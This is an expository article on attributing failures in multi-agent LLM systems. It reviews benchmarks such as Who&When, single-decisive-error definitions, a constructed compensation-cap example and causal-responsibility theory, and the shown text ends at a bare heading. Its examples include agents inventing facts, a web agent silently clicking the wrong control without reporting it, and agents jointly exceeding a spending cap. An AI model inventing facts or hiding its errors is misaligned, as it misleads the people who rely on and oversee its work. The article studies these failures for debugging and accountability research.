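# Attributing failures of AI agent systems to couplings, protocols and control loops instead of single agents

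## Systems of several AI agents, and what it means to attribute a failure

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that work alongside one another and affect one another's results. Many that companies now build use large language models, which are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word, and which can follow written instructions as a result. Failure attribution is the task of working out which part of such a system caused a run to fail. Engineers have mostly done this by hand, by reading logs, and since 2025 a growing line of research has tried to automate it.

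People usually attribute a failure to the agent that made the mistake. Some failures can't be attributed this way, because every agent followed its instructions and stayed within its permissions, and the harm came from their combined actions. The cause may instead be a message format that drops information the next agent needs, or a missing check.

### How such a system runs

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a guide from Australia's Gradient Institute, describes the software that turns a model into an agent. The agent works in a loop: the model writes a plan and names an action, one part of the software performs the action, another feeds the result back into the model's input, and the model writes the next plan. Further parts supply a memory and access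 to tools, such as a database search or a function that issues a refund. The guide uses words like "plan" only to mean that people would associate the model's output with planning if a human had produced it.

Agents often differ more in their roles than in their models. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) cites CAMEL, a framework in which a single language model supplies both an "AI user" and an "AI assistant" that differ mainly in their instructions. An agent's role also determines which tools it has and what information it can access. A customer-service department might use one agent to sort incoming requests, a second to handle technical faults and a third to take the difficult cases.

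In the survey's notation, the message agent *i* sends to agent *j* at a given moment depends on which agents they are and on the information available to *i*, which consists of its own history and any shared context it can access. If a customer's payment history isn't available to Support, its message to another agent can't reliably reflect that history. A handoff is the transfer of work or information from one agent to another. The protocol is the set of rules and message formats for exchanging information and authority.

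Agents can be connected in several ways. In one common design, a central agent called the orchestrator splits a task among specialists, who generally do not see the whole task. In another, agents talk freely among themselves with nobody in charge. Reid and colleagues describe a third design, in which each department of an organisation deploys its own long-running agent with its own job, and the agents interact only where their work overlaps. This is closer to how large organisations tend to acquire software. These agents may draw on the same limited resources, even though nobody has told them to compete.

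Agents can affect one another without exchanging messages. For example, one agent can write to a record that another later reads, or use up part of a shared budget. A coupling is any dependence, through messages or otherwise, in which one agent's behaviour, or the effect of that behaviour, varies with what another agent does.

### The turn-based picture and the trace

Research on attribution usually simplifies these systems by assuming that agents take turns. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) models a system with five parts: a set of agents, a set of possible states, a set of actions, a function φ(t) that gives the agent whose turn it is at time t, and a probability of moving from one state to the next given that agent's action. The state is everything the next action can depend on, such as the conversation so far and the contents of any files.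 Exactly one agent acts at each time, so a run is a single sequence of alternating states and actions, τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …), which stops when the system reaches an end state. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) still starts from the assumption of one agent per step.

After a failure, an investigator works from the trace, the ordered record of messages, tool calls and results from one run. A step is one entry in the trace, made by one agent. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark for attribution methods, records each step's number, the agent that acted, the input it received and the output it produced. This record is fairly detailed. If a log keeps only the outputs, the investigator has to guess what input each agent received.

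The turn-based picture can be misleading when agents work in parallel, as some frameworks allow. The trace still lists every entry in one order, so a reader can easily assume that earlier events influenced later ones. *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) instead represents a run as a graph of dependencies, in which two events may have no influence on each other and the same events can have several equally correct orders.

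Even with a complete trace, a failure often appears somewhere other than where it began. Reid and colleagues give an invented example from a manufacturer. A forecasting agent misreads 10,500 units on a bar chart as 105,000. The procurement agent relies on the forecast and rush-orders enough material for 105,000 units. The first visible sign of the error might be an invoice, several steps after the chart was read. This case is still easy in one respect, because an investigator who traces the number back finds an agent that made a mistake.

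### A failure without a faulty agent: the compensation cap

In a small constructed example, a company runs three customer-service agents: Support, Retention (which deals with customers who threaten to leave) and Billing. Each agent may credit a customer with up to $25 on its own authority, but the company caps the total credit for any one customer at $40. The example adapts a setting that Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) built in *EAIR* to study agents in enterprises, where the limit per agent was $20.

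In version one, a customer contacts Support and then Retention, and each pays $25. In version two, the same thing happens, and Billing pays another $20.

| | Version one | Version two |
|---|---|---|
| Support | $25 | $25 |
| Retention | $25 | $25 |
| Billing | – | $20 |
| Total | $50 | $70 |
| Amount over the $40 cap | $10 | $30 |

Every payment is within the limit of the agent that made it, but both totals exceed the cap. In this case the $25 limit is the only condition on a payment, so Retention followed its instructions even though it didn't look up earlier credits before paying. The agents also resolved the customer's complaints, so a test that checked only whether they had completed their tasks would record a success.

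The run counts as a failure because it violated a written requirement on the total. A violation of a system-wide requirement is an interaction failure when a coupling, a handoff or a shared resource contributes to it. Here the agents are coupled through the customer's remaining allowance, because whether Retention's $25 is harmless depends on what Support has already paid. Reid and colleagues warn organisations more generally that agents that are each safe on their own are not necessarily safe together.

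### Three uses of attribution

People who ask what a failure was due to may want to know what to repair, how much each agent contributed to the outcome, or who is responsible for it. The literature on AI agents tends to use the same terms for all three questions, which causes a good deal of confusion.

The most common purpose of attributing a failure is repair. Zhang and colleagues describe how developers run a system on a benchmark, find the component that caused the failure, change it and run the system again. *DCFA* (2026) justifies searching for one early mistake on the grounds that it is the most actionable point at which to repair the task. For this purpose, an attribution is good if the change it recommends prevents the failure from recurring without excessive expense or effort. More than one attribution can meet this standard. Li and colleagues distinguish failures in which two messages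 must both change before the run succeeds from failures in which changing either one is enough, and in the second kind either message is a correct answer to what should be fixed.

Fields with a longer history of accidents have learned to separate fixing problems from assigning fault. ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024), the civil aviation organisation's rules for investigating aircraft accidents, makes prevention the sole objective of a safety investigation and excludes apportioning blame or liability. Part of the reason is practical. *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes on system safety, lists a focus on blame among the common traps in understanding accidents, along with "root cause seduction". According to the notes, the belief that there is one root cause gives an illusion of control and leads organisations to fix symptoms but not the process that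 produced them, so the same accident keeps happening.

The second purpose is measurement. In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu and Najib (2026) want a measure of each agent's share in an outcome that takes differences in capability into account. In their example, two driverless cars approach an uncontrolled junction in the snow, neither brakes, and they collide. If they had braked, the first car would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6. Splitting the collision evenly because both cars did the same thing would ignore that braking was much more likely to have worked for the first car. Mu and Najib call the quantity "responsibility" but state that they do not aim to formalise moral responsibility, so an agent's share is not a verdict of fault.

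They left out the third purpose, which is to hold someone responsible. This means treating them as the one who must answer for the outcome, and having caused it is not enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* entry, a young child can cause an outcome without having the capacities that moral responsibility requires. Similarly, an adult who sets off an explosion by flipping a switch, with no reason to expect one, may not be to blame.

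A clear wrong can also occur with nobody responsible for it. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) uses a familiar definition, under which a party is responsible for an outcome only if it could have prevented it, and applies it to two factories that each hold a quantity of a pollutant. Some combinations of their decisions break the environmental rule, yet neither factory is responsible under the definition. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Software agents add a further difficulty because, by convention, they cannot be blamed. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that this tempts people to look for a human scapegoat, and argues that in a system of many AI agents a chain of responsibility may have no unique end.

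Answering one of these questions does not necessarily answer the others, as the compensation case shows. Suppose the company installs a program that adds up a customer's credits and refuses any payment that would take the total past $40. This repairs both versions, but it does not measure how much Retention's payment contributed or settle whether anyone was at fault for the lack of such a program. If a measure of contribution gives Support and Retention equal shares in version one, the company might conclude that it should lower both agents' limits equally, say to $20. That would fix version one, because two payments of $20 total $40, but three agents paying $20 each would still take the customer to $60. Responsibility depends on facts that the trace does not contain, such as who set the limits and whether anyone had the job of watching the cap.

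A rule in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* mixes the purposes. If an agent invents a fact and a verifier two steps later lets it through, the benchmark attributes the failure to the verifier, whose job is to catch such errors. This may well be sound advice on repair, but it is an incomplete causal account because the failure also required the invented fact. The rule rests on an assigned duty, so it is hard to apply to the compensation cap, where no agent has the duty of checking the total.

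### What a failure can be due to

The purpose of an attribution limits what we can sensibly blame for a failure, but the candidates include more than individual agents. Each of the following is a different claim about the same $50.

| The failure is due to | What that would mean in version one |
|---|---|
| An agent | Retention pays too readily and needs other instructions or another model |
| A step | Retention's payment, the entry at which the total passes $40 |
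| A pair or set of agents | Support and Retention together, since neither payment alone exceeds $40 |
| A message channel | Support's note to Retention left out the credit that Support had just paid |
| A protocol | The form for passing on a customer has no field for earlier credits |
| A feedback loop | Each credit prompts the customer to complain again, which brings another credit |
| A missing control | Nothing adds up the customer's credits before a payment goes out |

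Some of these claims depend on facts that the case does not supply. An investigator would have to check whether Support sent Retention a note at all, and whether the customer had good reasons to complain twice, in which case the complaints were not a feedback loop. Several of the claims can also be true at once. For example, a form without a field for credits would explain why Support's note omitted the payment, and a program that checked the total would have made the omission harmless.

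A faulty agent and a faulty channel are easy to confuse in a trace, because both leave a wrong statement in some agent's output. *BLADE* (2026) distinguishes an agent that faithfully passes on incorrect information from one that introduces an error by misreading a correct source. The repair the second agent needs would not help the first, because the first agent's error originated upstream.

Researchers have sorted failures along similar lines for some time. In their survey, Qi and colleagues review one scheme that places root causes at the level of the agent, the workflow or the platform, and another, limited to handoffs, that divides faults into missing data, drifting references, corrupted signals and capability gaps. These categories already include causes other than agents. But according to the survey, most methods for attributing the failure of a particular run still assume a single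 cause with a single effect. The survey's own attribution formula returns one agent and one time step, though Qi and colleagues remark that it could be extended to several.

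## The single decisive error: how current methods assign fault

Most automated methods name one agent and one step because they share Zhang and colleagues' 2025 definition of a decisive error, which is a mistaken step whose correction would have turned the failed run into a success. A method that follows this definition has to compare the actual run with a hypothetical one and then choose a single step.

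### The formal definition

Write Z(τ) = 1 if the run τ failed and Z(τ) = 0 if it succeeded. The pair (i, t) stands for a mistake by agent i at time t. The test keeps every step before t, replaces the mistaken action with a correct one, and calls the resulting run τ′. Each mistake then gets an indicator:

Δ(i, t) = 1 if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0; otherwise Δ(i, t) = 0.

A mistake is decisive if its indicator is 1. If several mistakes in a run qualify, Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest, the one with the smallest t. They hold the agent that made it responsible for the failure.

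In the earlier example, the forecasting agent misread 10,500 units as 105,000. If that misreading were corrected but the rest of the trace stayed the same, the procurement agent would still order material for 105,000 units. Zhang and colleagues therefore specify that the later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness".

Some adjustment is clearly necessary, but the clause doesn't specify how much. Suppose the procurement agent also sent its order to the wrong supplier, for reasons unrelated to the chart. If "ensure correctness" means that later mistakes disappear too, correcting the chart reading makes the run succeed, and the misread chart is the decisive error. If the agents instead carry on from the corrected number, the order still goes to the wrong supplier and the run fails. Correcting only the supplier would not prevent the failure either, so on this reading the run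 has no decisive error. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* uses the same benchmark but is closer to the second reading, since its definition lets the later execution "unfold accordingly".

If everything after the correction goes right, as the generous reading assumes, correcting almost any early mistake leads to success, even a mistake that did no harm. The rule that picks the earliest decisive error would then tend to pick the first mistake of any kind.

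### The Who&When benchmark

To compare methods, Zhang and colleagues built Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs from 127 systems, each labeled with an agent, a step and a reason for the failure. A program called CaptainAgent assembled 126 of the systems, one team per question, and their logs have at most ten steps. The other 58 runs come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system in which an orchestrator directs agents that browse the web, read files and run code. Its logs can reach 130 steps. All the questions come from GAIA and AssistantBench, two public tests for AI assistants.

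Three experts wrote the labels. They split the logs among themselves, discussed the cases they were unsure of until they all agreed, and then checked one another's work. The whole process took about 84 hours in total. They judged from the logs and did not rerun the systems with the mistakes corrected, so each label is an expert opinion about what would have happened.

The experts' guidelines also differ from the formula. The formula picks the earliest decisive error, but the experts had to name the agent that made the most serious mistake. The formula returns nothing if no single correction would make the run succeed, whereas the experts had to name one agent even when none had made an obvious mistake. The main prompts for the AI judges contain the same requirement. An expert who read a log from the compensation cap example would therefore have had to blame Support, Retention or Billing.

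### Scores in 2025 and in late 2026

Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of having a language model read a log:

- **All-at-once:** the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- **Step-by-step:** the model reads the log one entry at a time and stops at the first entry it judges to be a mistake.
- **Binary search:** the model says which half of the log contains the mistake, then does the same with that half, until one step is left.

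They scored each method by how often it named the right agent and how often it named the exact step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that agent accuracy is the coarser measure, because an agent may act many times in a run and a judge can name the right agent but the wrong turn.

The best results in 2025, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge, were 53.5% for naming the agent, using the all-at-once method, and 14.2% for naming the step, using the step-by-step method. Random guessing would have found the right step in 19% of the algorithm-generated runs and 4% of the hand-crafted ones, so the step result was barely useful.

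Scores have risen a good deal since then. Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*, reran ten earlier methods, including RAFFLES, alongside their own, which selects steps by following handoffs and repeated content. *Error-Propagation Modeling* introduced EMFA, which traces how errors spread through a run. The table gives the highest scores from the two papers' comparisons, which date from October and November 2026.

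| Runs | Target | Best score | Method and judge model | Judge given the correct answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm-generated (126) | Agent | 71.4% | CoLFA, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Yes |
| Algorithm-generated (126) | Step | 54.8% | CoLFA, GLM-5.3-Flash | Yes |
| Hand-crafted (58) | Agent | 74.1% | EMFA, GPT-4o | No |
| Hand-crafted (58) | Step | 36.2% | RAFFLES, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Yes |

The last column matters because developers often know the correct answer when they test a system but rarely after deployment. Without the answer, EMFA found the right step in 50.0% of the algorithm-generated runs and 32.8% of the hand-crafted ones. The hand-crafted set is so small that RAFFLES's lead of 3.4 percentage points over CoLFA, when both used Claude Sonnet 5.5, amounts to two runs.

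Long traces remain much harder. Luo and colleagues also used LongRCA, a benchmark of 1,140 traces that average 156 steps, without giving the judge the correct answers. The best method identified the exact step in 23.6% of the traces.

### What a high score can rest on

A method might score well without working out what caused the failure. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) studied a single agent that serves simulated airline and retail customers. A rule that always names the last step, without reading the run, agreed with the paper's labels 67% to 96% of the time, depending on the data.

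Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failed runs to look for the earliest action that put the customer's goal out of reach, and found one in only 66. In most of the others, the agent stopped too soon, so no action had made success impossible. By convention, the label then marks the point where the agent gave up, usually at or near the end. The share of failures with a confirmed decisive step ranged from about 2% in retail tasks to nearly 40% in airline tasks, so neither figure should be assumed to hold for systems of several agents. Still, the study undermines the assumption that every failed run contains a decisive step.

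Newer benchmarks use deliberately caused failures to try to get firmer labels. Who&When Pro, the largest of these, has 12,326 failed runs. According to *ReCast* (2026), its builders started from successful runs, injected one error into each, and kept only the runs that then failed. This is better causal evidence than an annotator's opinion because each run was tested with and without the error. However, the method excludes failures that require two new errors, since only one was injected into each run. *DeFA* (2026) notes that some of these runs still have more than one acceptable answer.

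Injected errors can also be easy to recognise from their wording alone, without tracing what caused the failure. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple word-based classifier that scores each step on its own. In the two Who&When Pro systems that record the agents' reasoning, the classifier found 95% to 100% of the injected errors. GPT-4.1, which read the whole run, found 58.8% in one of those systems.

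A second benchmark, AFTraj, mixes injected errors with errors agents made on their own. A similar classifier found 65.7% of the injected errors but only 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% and 54.5%. A developer who chose a debugging tool by its score on injected errors could easily pick the worse one for real failures.

Some later benchmarks allow more than one error per run. *CatchBench* (2026) lists several of these benchmarks, including TRAIL, in which people marked 841 errors in 148 traces, or between five and six per trace. Benchmarks of this kind don't identify which of the errors affected the outcome.

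### How far experts agree

The Who&When annotators were unsure of 15% to 30% of their own labels. They resolved these cases by discussion, so the published dataset gives one answer per run and doesn't record their uncertainty.

Some of the doubt came from missing information. The logs in Who&When contain what each agent wrote but not the full input it received. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* estimates that for at least 21% of the runs, a developer cannot reliably attribute the failure from such a log. Its own benchmark, TraceElephant, records inputs as well, and three annotators labelled its 220 failed runs under a shared set of rules. With these fuller records and shared rules, the annotators agreed fairly well even before discussion, scoring 0.72 on which agent was at fault and 0.64 on which step, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

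Annotators agree much less without common rules. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents MP-Bench, a benchmark built from 289 logs. Three experts independently reviewed every log and decided whether each step helped cause the failure, why, and what the agent should have done instead. Of the steps that at least one expert flagged, all three flagged 16.2%, two flagged 27.8%, and only one flagged 56.1%. Pairs of experts disagreed in up to about 60% of cases.

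They attribute the disagreement to experts' different ideas of how the task should have gone. In one of their examples, an analyst who expects the agents to start with a web search blames the step that wrote code instead, while another analyst accepts the code and blames a different step. This explanation is plausible, but the 60% figure does not directly measure the error in Who&When's labels. The MP-Bench experts could flag as many steps as they liked and received no guidance on what should count, which leaves more room for disagreement than asking for one answer under a shared rule.

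A re-reading of Who&When found problems that more discussion among the annotators might not have fixed. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model read 88 of the runs in full and record where each error first entered. In 37 of them, the error entered before the step that the human label marks as decisive. The two steps can differ because an early error may be harmless until a later step acts on it.

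Their other finding is a bigger problem for the labels, and it came from a plain text search of all the logs, so it doesn't depend on a model's judgement. In 26 of the 58 hand-crafted runs, the model provider's content filter cut off the orchestrator, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. The labels for these runs still name an agent, usually one other than the orchestrator. That agent may well have made a mistake earlier, but a developer who read only the label wouldn't learn that the final answer came from the software, and the same failure could happen again after any change to the agent.

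### Ranked answers instead of one

MP-Bench keeps the disagreement among its three experts by ranking steps according to how many of them flagged each one. A developer can start with the steps that all three flagged, where the case for a repair is strongest, and work down.

In and colleagues treat the AI judge in the same way. They usually run it three times, rank the steps by how often it names them, and compare the two rankings using nDCG. This measure divides the value of each step on the judge's list by log₂(position + 1), so that lower positions count for less, then adds up the results and divides the sum by the highest possible total.

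In an invented example, experts give step 1 three votes, step 3 two votes, and steps 2 and 4 one vote each. A judge lists steps 3, 1 and 2, in that order. If each vote is worth one point, the list scores 2/1 + 3/1.58 + 1/2 ≈ 4.39. A perfect list of all four steps would score 5.19, so the judge's nDCG is about 0.85. Under Who&When's scoring, with step 1 as the label, the same judge would get zero for putting step 3 first.

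On a version of the score that gives extra weight to the steps with most agreement, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best single model in the study, scored 0.44 on the hand-crafted runs and 0.79 on the automatically built ones, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for random lists. In and colleagues conclude that the early results made language models look worse at attribution than they were because the benchmarks accepted only one answer.

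This is probably part of the explanation, but their results don't establish that it is the main one. An nDCG of 0.44 isn't comparable with an accuracy of 14%, and most of their models were newer than the GPT-4o used in the 2025 study. Scores have also improved a lot on the original labels. In experiments by Luo and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5.5 found the right step in 3.4% of the hand-crafted runs when it read the whole log at once, and in 36.2% when it used RAFFLES. The model and the labels were the same in both cases, so much of the early weakness must have come from the methods.

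### The missed-recovery rule

Even a perfect method needs a rule for runs in which one agent makes a mistake and another fails to catch it. Zhang and colleagues look for the correction that would have saved the run. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* gives a different answer because it blames the earliest step at which failure is inevitable, meaning that every feasible continuation fails.

Suppose a research agent invents a fact at step 4, a verifier approves it at step 6, and a writer puts it in the final answer at step 7. Correcting either step 4 or step 6 would have made the run succeed, so Zhang and colleagues' rule assigns the fault to the earlier step, and so to the research agent. The other rule assigns it to the verifier at step 6, because the run could still have succeeded after step 4, when the verifier might have caught the invented fact.

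The formal definition alone doesn't quite give this result. The writer could still have noticed the problem after step 6, so strictly speaking failure was not inevitable until the answer went out. The benchmark stops at step 6 because, as noted earlier, its criteria also include whose job it was to catch the error.

Under this convention, some questions of fault are settled before anyone reads a trace. If a company adds a verifier to an existing system, blame for an invented fact that the verifier misses shifts from the research agent to the verifier, even though the research agent is as unreliable as before. If the research agent invents 100 facts and the verifier catches 95, the verifier gets the blame for all five failures and the research agent for none. A developer who looked only at these totals would keep improving the verifier and leave the research agent alone.

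Other researchers have chosen the opposite convention. In *SearchAuditor* (2026), which presents a method for auditing agents that carry out long searches, annotators label the earliest error that established the failure rather than its later consequences. EMFA likewise gives priority to the step that introduced an error over the steps that passed it on or exposed it. Both conventions are reasonable, since a developer may want to fix either the source of the error or the check. But a method that follows one convention will lose points on a benchmark that uses the other, and readers can't tell from the score that the disagreement was about the rule rather than the facts.

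### Why the single error remains the usual target

Despite these problems, most researchers still ask for a single error. One sensible reason is that it takes less work. With one label per run, anyone can compare two methods by counting matches. The Who&When labels took about 28 minutes of expert time per run, whereas MP-Bench needed 72 minutes, largely because three people read every log. Automated methods can also need little computation. CoLFA uses about 7,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) per Who&When trace, which makes it practical to run on every failure.

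The claim that a particular step caused a failure can also be tested. One method in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* proposes up to three candidate errors, reruns the system to each of those steps, steers the agent away from the mistake and checks the next three steps. This raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%. The method does not finish the run, partly because many failures came from the design of the whole system, so even a successful correction might not lead to success in the end. The check can therefore confirm that a step was locally harmful, but not that it was the decisive error, because an error is decisive only if correcting it makes the whole run succeed.

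The most persuasive reason to name a single error is that it gives a developer something to edit. *SearchAuditor* pairs each label with a written repair instruction, broken into three to five requirements that a valid repair must meet. Qi and colleagues similarly argue in their survey that attribution narrows the search for improvements. The labels can be useful even if some are wrong. On the hand-crafted runs, all three of the original methods were usually wrong about the exact step, but they correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that made decisive errors most often, so a team with limited time would have known where to start.

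There is less evidence that such edits work. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether correcting the steps their method identifies makes runs succeed. The repairs a method recommends can fail even when it closely matches the annotators' labels.

One modest change to the definition is to accept several steps instead of one. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) argues that changing one step at a time cannot capture failures caused by several errors together, so it looks for a set of steps. Each step in the set must contain an error that no later step corrected, such as an invented fact, a wrong tool call or a mishandled tool failure. This definition would cover the company with both a misread chart and a wrong supplier, but not the compensation cap, where each payment was correct on its own but the agents together exceeded the limit.

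## Why a single agent and step cannot represent a jointly produced harm

Zhang and colleagues define a decisive error as a kind of mistake. Each payment in the compensation cap example was correct under the agents' own instructions, so strictly speaking the decisive-error rule doesn't apply to any of them, and an investigator has no mistake to correct.

An investigator who still had to name a single agent could relax the rule and count a payment as an error if refusing it would have kept the customer's total within $40. The relaxed rule sometimes gives an answer, but that answer depends on details that have little to do with how the harm happened.

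### The relaxed rule in both versions

In version one, refusing either payment leaves the customer with $25, so both payments qualify. The tie-break selects the earlier one, Support's. If the customer had contacted Retention first, the answer would be Retention, even though the payments, the total and the instructions would be the same.

The opposite tie-break is equally defensible. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reruns a system from each step in turn, lets the agents decide again from there, and picks the latest step at which a new decision can still change the outcome. Suppose each agent pays 80% of the time. Rerunning from Support's step, where both agents decide again, breaks the cap in 64% of runs, and rerunning from Retention's step breaks it in 80%. New decisions from either step sometimes prevent the breach, so the method picks the later step and blames Retention. If the agents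 always pay when their instructions allow it, new decisions change nothing and the method finds no cause.

In version two, Billing adds a payment of $20.

| Payment refused | Customer still receives | Amount over the cap |
|---|---|---|
| None | $70 | $30 |
| Support's $25 | $45 | $5 |
| Retention's $25 | $45 | $5 |
| Billing's $20 | $50 | $10 |
| Any two | $20 or $25 | – |

No single refusal would have prevented the breach, so the set of decisive errors is empty. The rule therefore identifies no agent or step, even though the breach is three times as large as the one in version one.

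This calculation holds the other payments fixed. The generous reading of the rule lets an investigator refuse Support's payment and also correct Retention's and Billing's, which brings the total within the cap. Support is again the answer, but only because it paid first and the later payments were corrected too. Real reruns fall between these two readings. *Who Broke the System?* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026) observes that altering one step often changes the later prompts, tool results and coordination, so different reruns can point to different actions. Its method nevertheless looks for a single decisive step.

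If no single correction would prevent the failure, *DCFA* defines the decisive error as the one whose correction reduces the failure most. Support's and Retention's payments tie when the failure is measured in dollars, and refusing only one would still leave the company $5 over the cap.

Li and colleagues look for every smallest set of corrections that makes the run succeed, instead of requiring a single answer. For version one, these sets are Support's payment alone and Retention's payment alone. For version two, they are the three possible pairs. In 30 of their simulated workflows, two messages had to change. Trying one correction at a time identified none of these repairs, while also trying pairs identified all 30. The experiment assumed that a correct replacement for each message was available, which is a generous assumption for real failures.

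Some evidence suggests that a single label also fits real traces badly. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 of the hand-crafted Who&When runs and judged the label uncertain in 14. In five of those 14, they couldn't sensibly pick one agent because the problem was in the coordination. In one run, the orchestrator told the web-browsing agent to click a control that didn't exist, and that agent clicked an unrelated one without reporting the problem. GPT-5 matched the labelled step in 53% of the 15 clear runs but only 7% of the 14 uncertain ones. However, both agents in the example made a mistake, so we can't tell from these runs how often a harm arises without any agent making one.

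### What one score per agent leaves out

Giving every agent a score instead of naming one can't work in general either, as a counting argument shows.

To know how several agents combine to produce a harm, an investigator needs the outcome for every coalition, meaning every subset of agents whose actions are kept while the others' are removed. There are 2ⁿ subsets of *n* agents. The empty one serves as the baseline of zero, which leaves 2ⁿ − 1 values that can vary freely. For three agents that makes seven. In version two, measured in dollars over the cap, they are:

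- 0 for each agent alone
- 10 for Support and Retention
- 5 for Support and Billing
- 5 for Retention and Billing
- 30 for all three

A list of scores for the same agents has only three numbers. With ten agents, the comparison is 1,023 values against ten.

So if small changes in the outcomes make only small changes in the scores, some systems that behave differently must receive the same scores. Without that condition, someone could in principle encode seven numbers in the digits of three, but nobody could interpret the result.

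Naming one agent loses even more information. If we care only about whether the total exceeds the cap, and an extra payment never undoes a breach, there are 18 different patterns in which three agents' payments can lead to a breach. A method that names one agent or nobody has four possible answers, so at least one answer must cover five or more patterns.

Any summary loses information, but naming a single agent and step can lose the information that a repair depends on. Suppose three companies each have three agents and a cap of $40.

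| Each agent pays | Payments needed to exceed $40 | Payments the company must refuse | Equal share of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | Three | One | 1/3 |
| $25 | Two | Two | 1/3 |
| $45 | One | Three | 1/3 |

Any method that treats identical agents alike and divides the whole harm among them assigns each agent one third in all three companies. In the third company, each agent's limit is above the cap and needs to be lowered. In the first two, each limit is acceptable on its own, and only the combined payments exceed the cap.

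### Causes that consist of several payments

The same difficulty arose in work on causation long before anyone built systems of AI agents. Under the usual legal test, A caused B if B would not have happened but for A. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) illustrates the limits of this test with a standard example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, so her throw fails the test even though it clearly caused the bottle to break.

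In 2001, Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl published a definition of actual causation, the causation of one particular event, and they revised it in 2005. They represent a situation as a set of variables and equations that determine each variable's value from the others. For the cap, the variables are the three payments S, R and B, plus a variable for the breach, which equals 1 if S + R + B > 40 and 0 otherwise. An investigator can change a payment and recalculate the breach variable.

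In outline, an event or a set of events is a cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The events and the outcome both happened.
2. Changing the events would have prevented the outcome, in some permitted version of the surrounding circumstances.
3. No smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

The definitions differ in which circumstances the second condition permits. The 2001 and 2005 definitions let an investigator imagine, within certain restrictions, that other variables had different values. Under these definitions, Support's payment in version two is a cause, because the breach would have depended on it if Retention had paid nothing. Halpern's 2015 definition is stricter and lets an investigator hold other variables only at the values they actually had.

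Under the stricter definition, no single payment in version two is a cause, because the other two always total more than $40. Changing any two payments prevents the breach, so each of the three pairs is a cause and each payment is only part of one. In version one, each payment is a cause by itself under all the definitions. The 2015 definition therefore distinguishes the two versions, and it gives the same result whatever order the customer contacts the agents in.

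Halpern discusses a similar case in which company A dumps 100 kg of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60 kg, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kg to kill them, each company is a cause. If 50 kg is enough, neither company alone is a cause, but the two together are. If the threshold is 80 kg, the 2015 definition makes A the sole cause, because A's pollution would kill the fish without B's, but B's would not kill them without A's. Halpern isn't sure this last answer is right, since B would typically count as a contributor under the law.

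The results also depend on how the investigator describes the situation. Suppose we add variables that record which payment took the running total past $40. In version two, that was Retention's. We can now hold fixed the fact that Billing's payment did not take the total past $40, much as Halpern holds fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle. The breach then depends on Support's payment and also on Retention's, so each becomes a cause by itself. Billing's payment is no longer part of a cause, and the order of the payments matters again.

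Halpern defends this sensitivity by arguing that the choice of variables reflects what the investigator cares about. That seems reasonable for the cap. If the company's rule concerns the final total, the simpler description is better because it doesn't matter when the total crossed the cap. But if the rule requires someone to raise an alarm as soon as a customer passes $40, the more detailed description is better.

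### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* extends the earlier definition of causation to measure degrees of responsibility. An event's degree of responsibility for an outcome is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that event. An event that isn't a cause has degree 0. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each winning vote has degree 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters must switch before the result depends on any one remaining vote, so each vote has degree 1/6.

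Each payment in version one has degree 1. In version two, a given payment matters only once one other payment is removed, so each has degree 1/2. The degrees are not shares of the harm, since they add up to 2 in version one and 1.5 in version two. Each payment's degree also halves from version one to version two, while the amount over the cap triples. This makes sense only if the degree measures how close a payment came to settling the outcome, and Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. Even so, *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) reports that the measure roughly matches how people assign responsibility.

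The measure distinguishes the three companies in the table above, giving each agent a score of 1 in the first, 1/2 in the second and 1/3 in the third. But it still gives only one score per agent, so some different systems must get the same scores. Suppose Support could pay $45 in version two, while Retention and Billing still paid $25 and $20. Support alone would exceed the cap, and so would the other two together. All three agents would still score 1/2, so the company could not tell from the scores that Support's own limit was too high.

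### Whether someone could have prevented it

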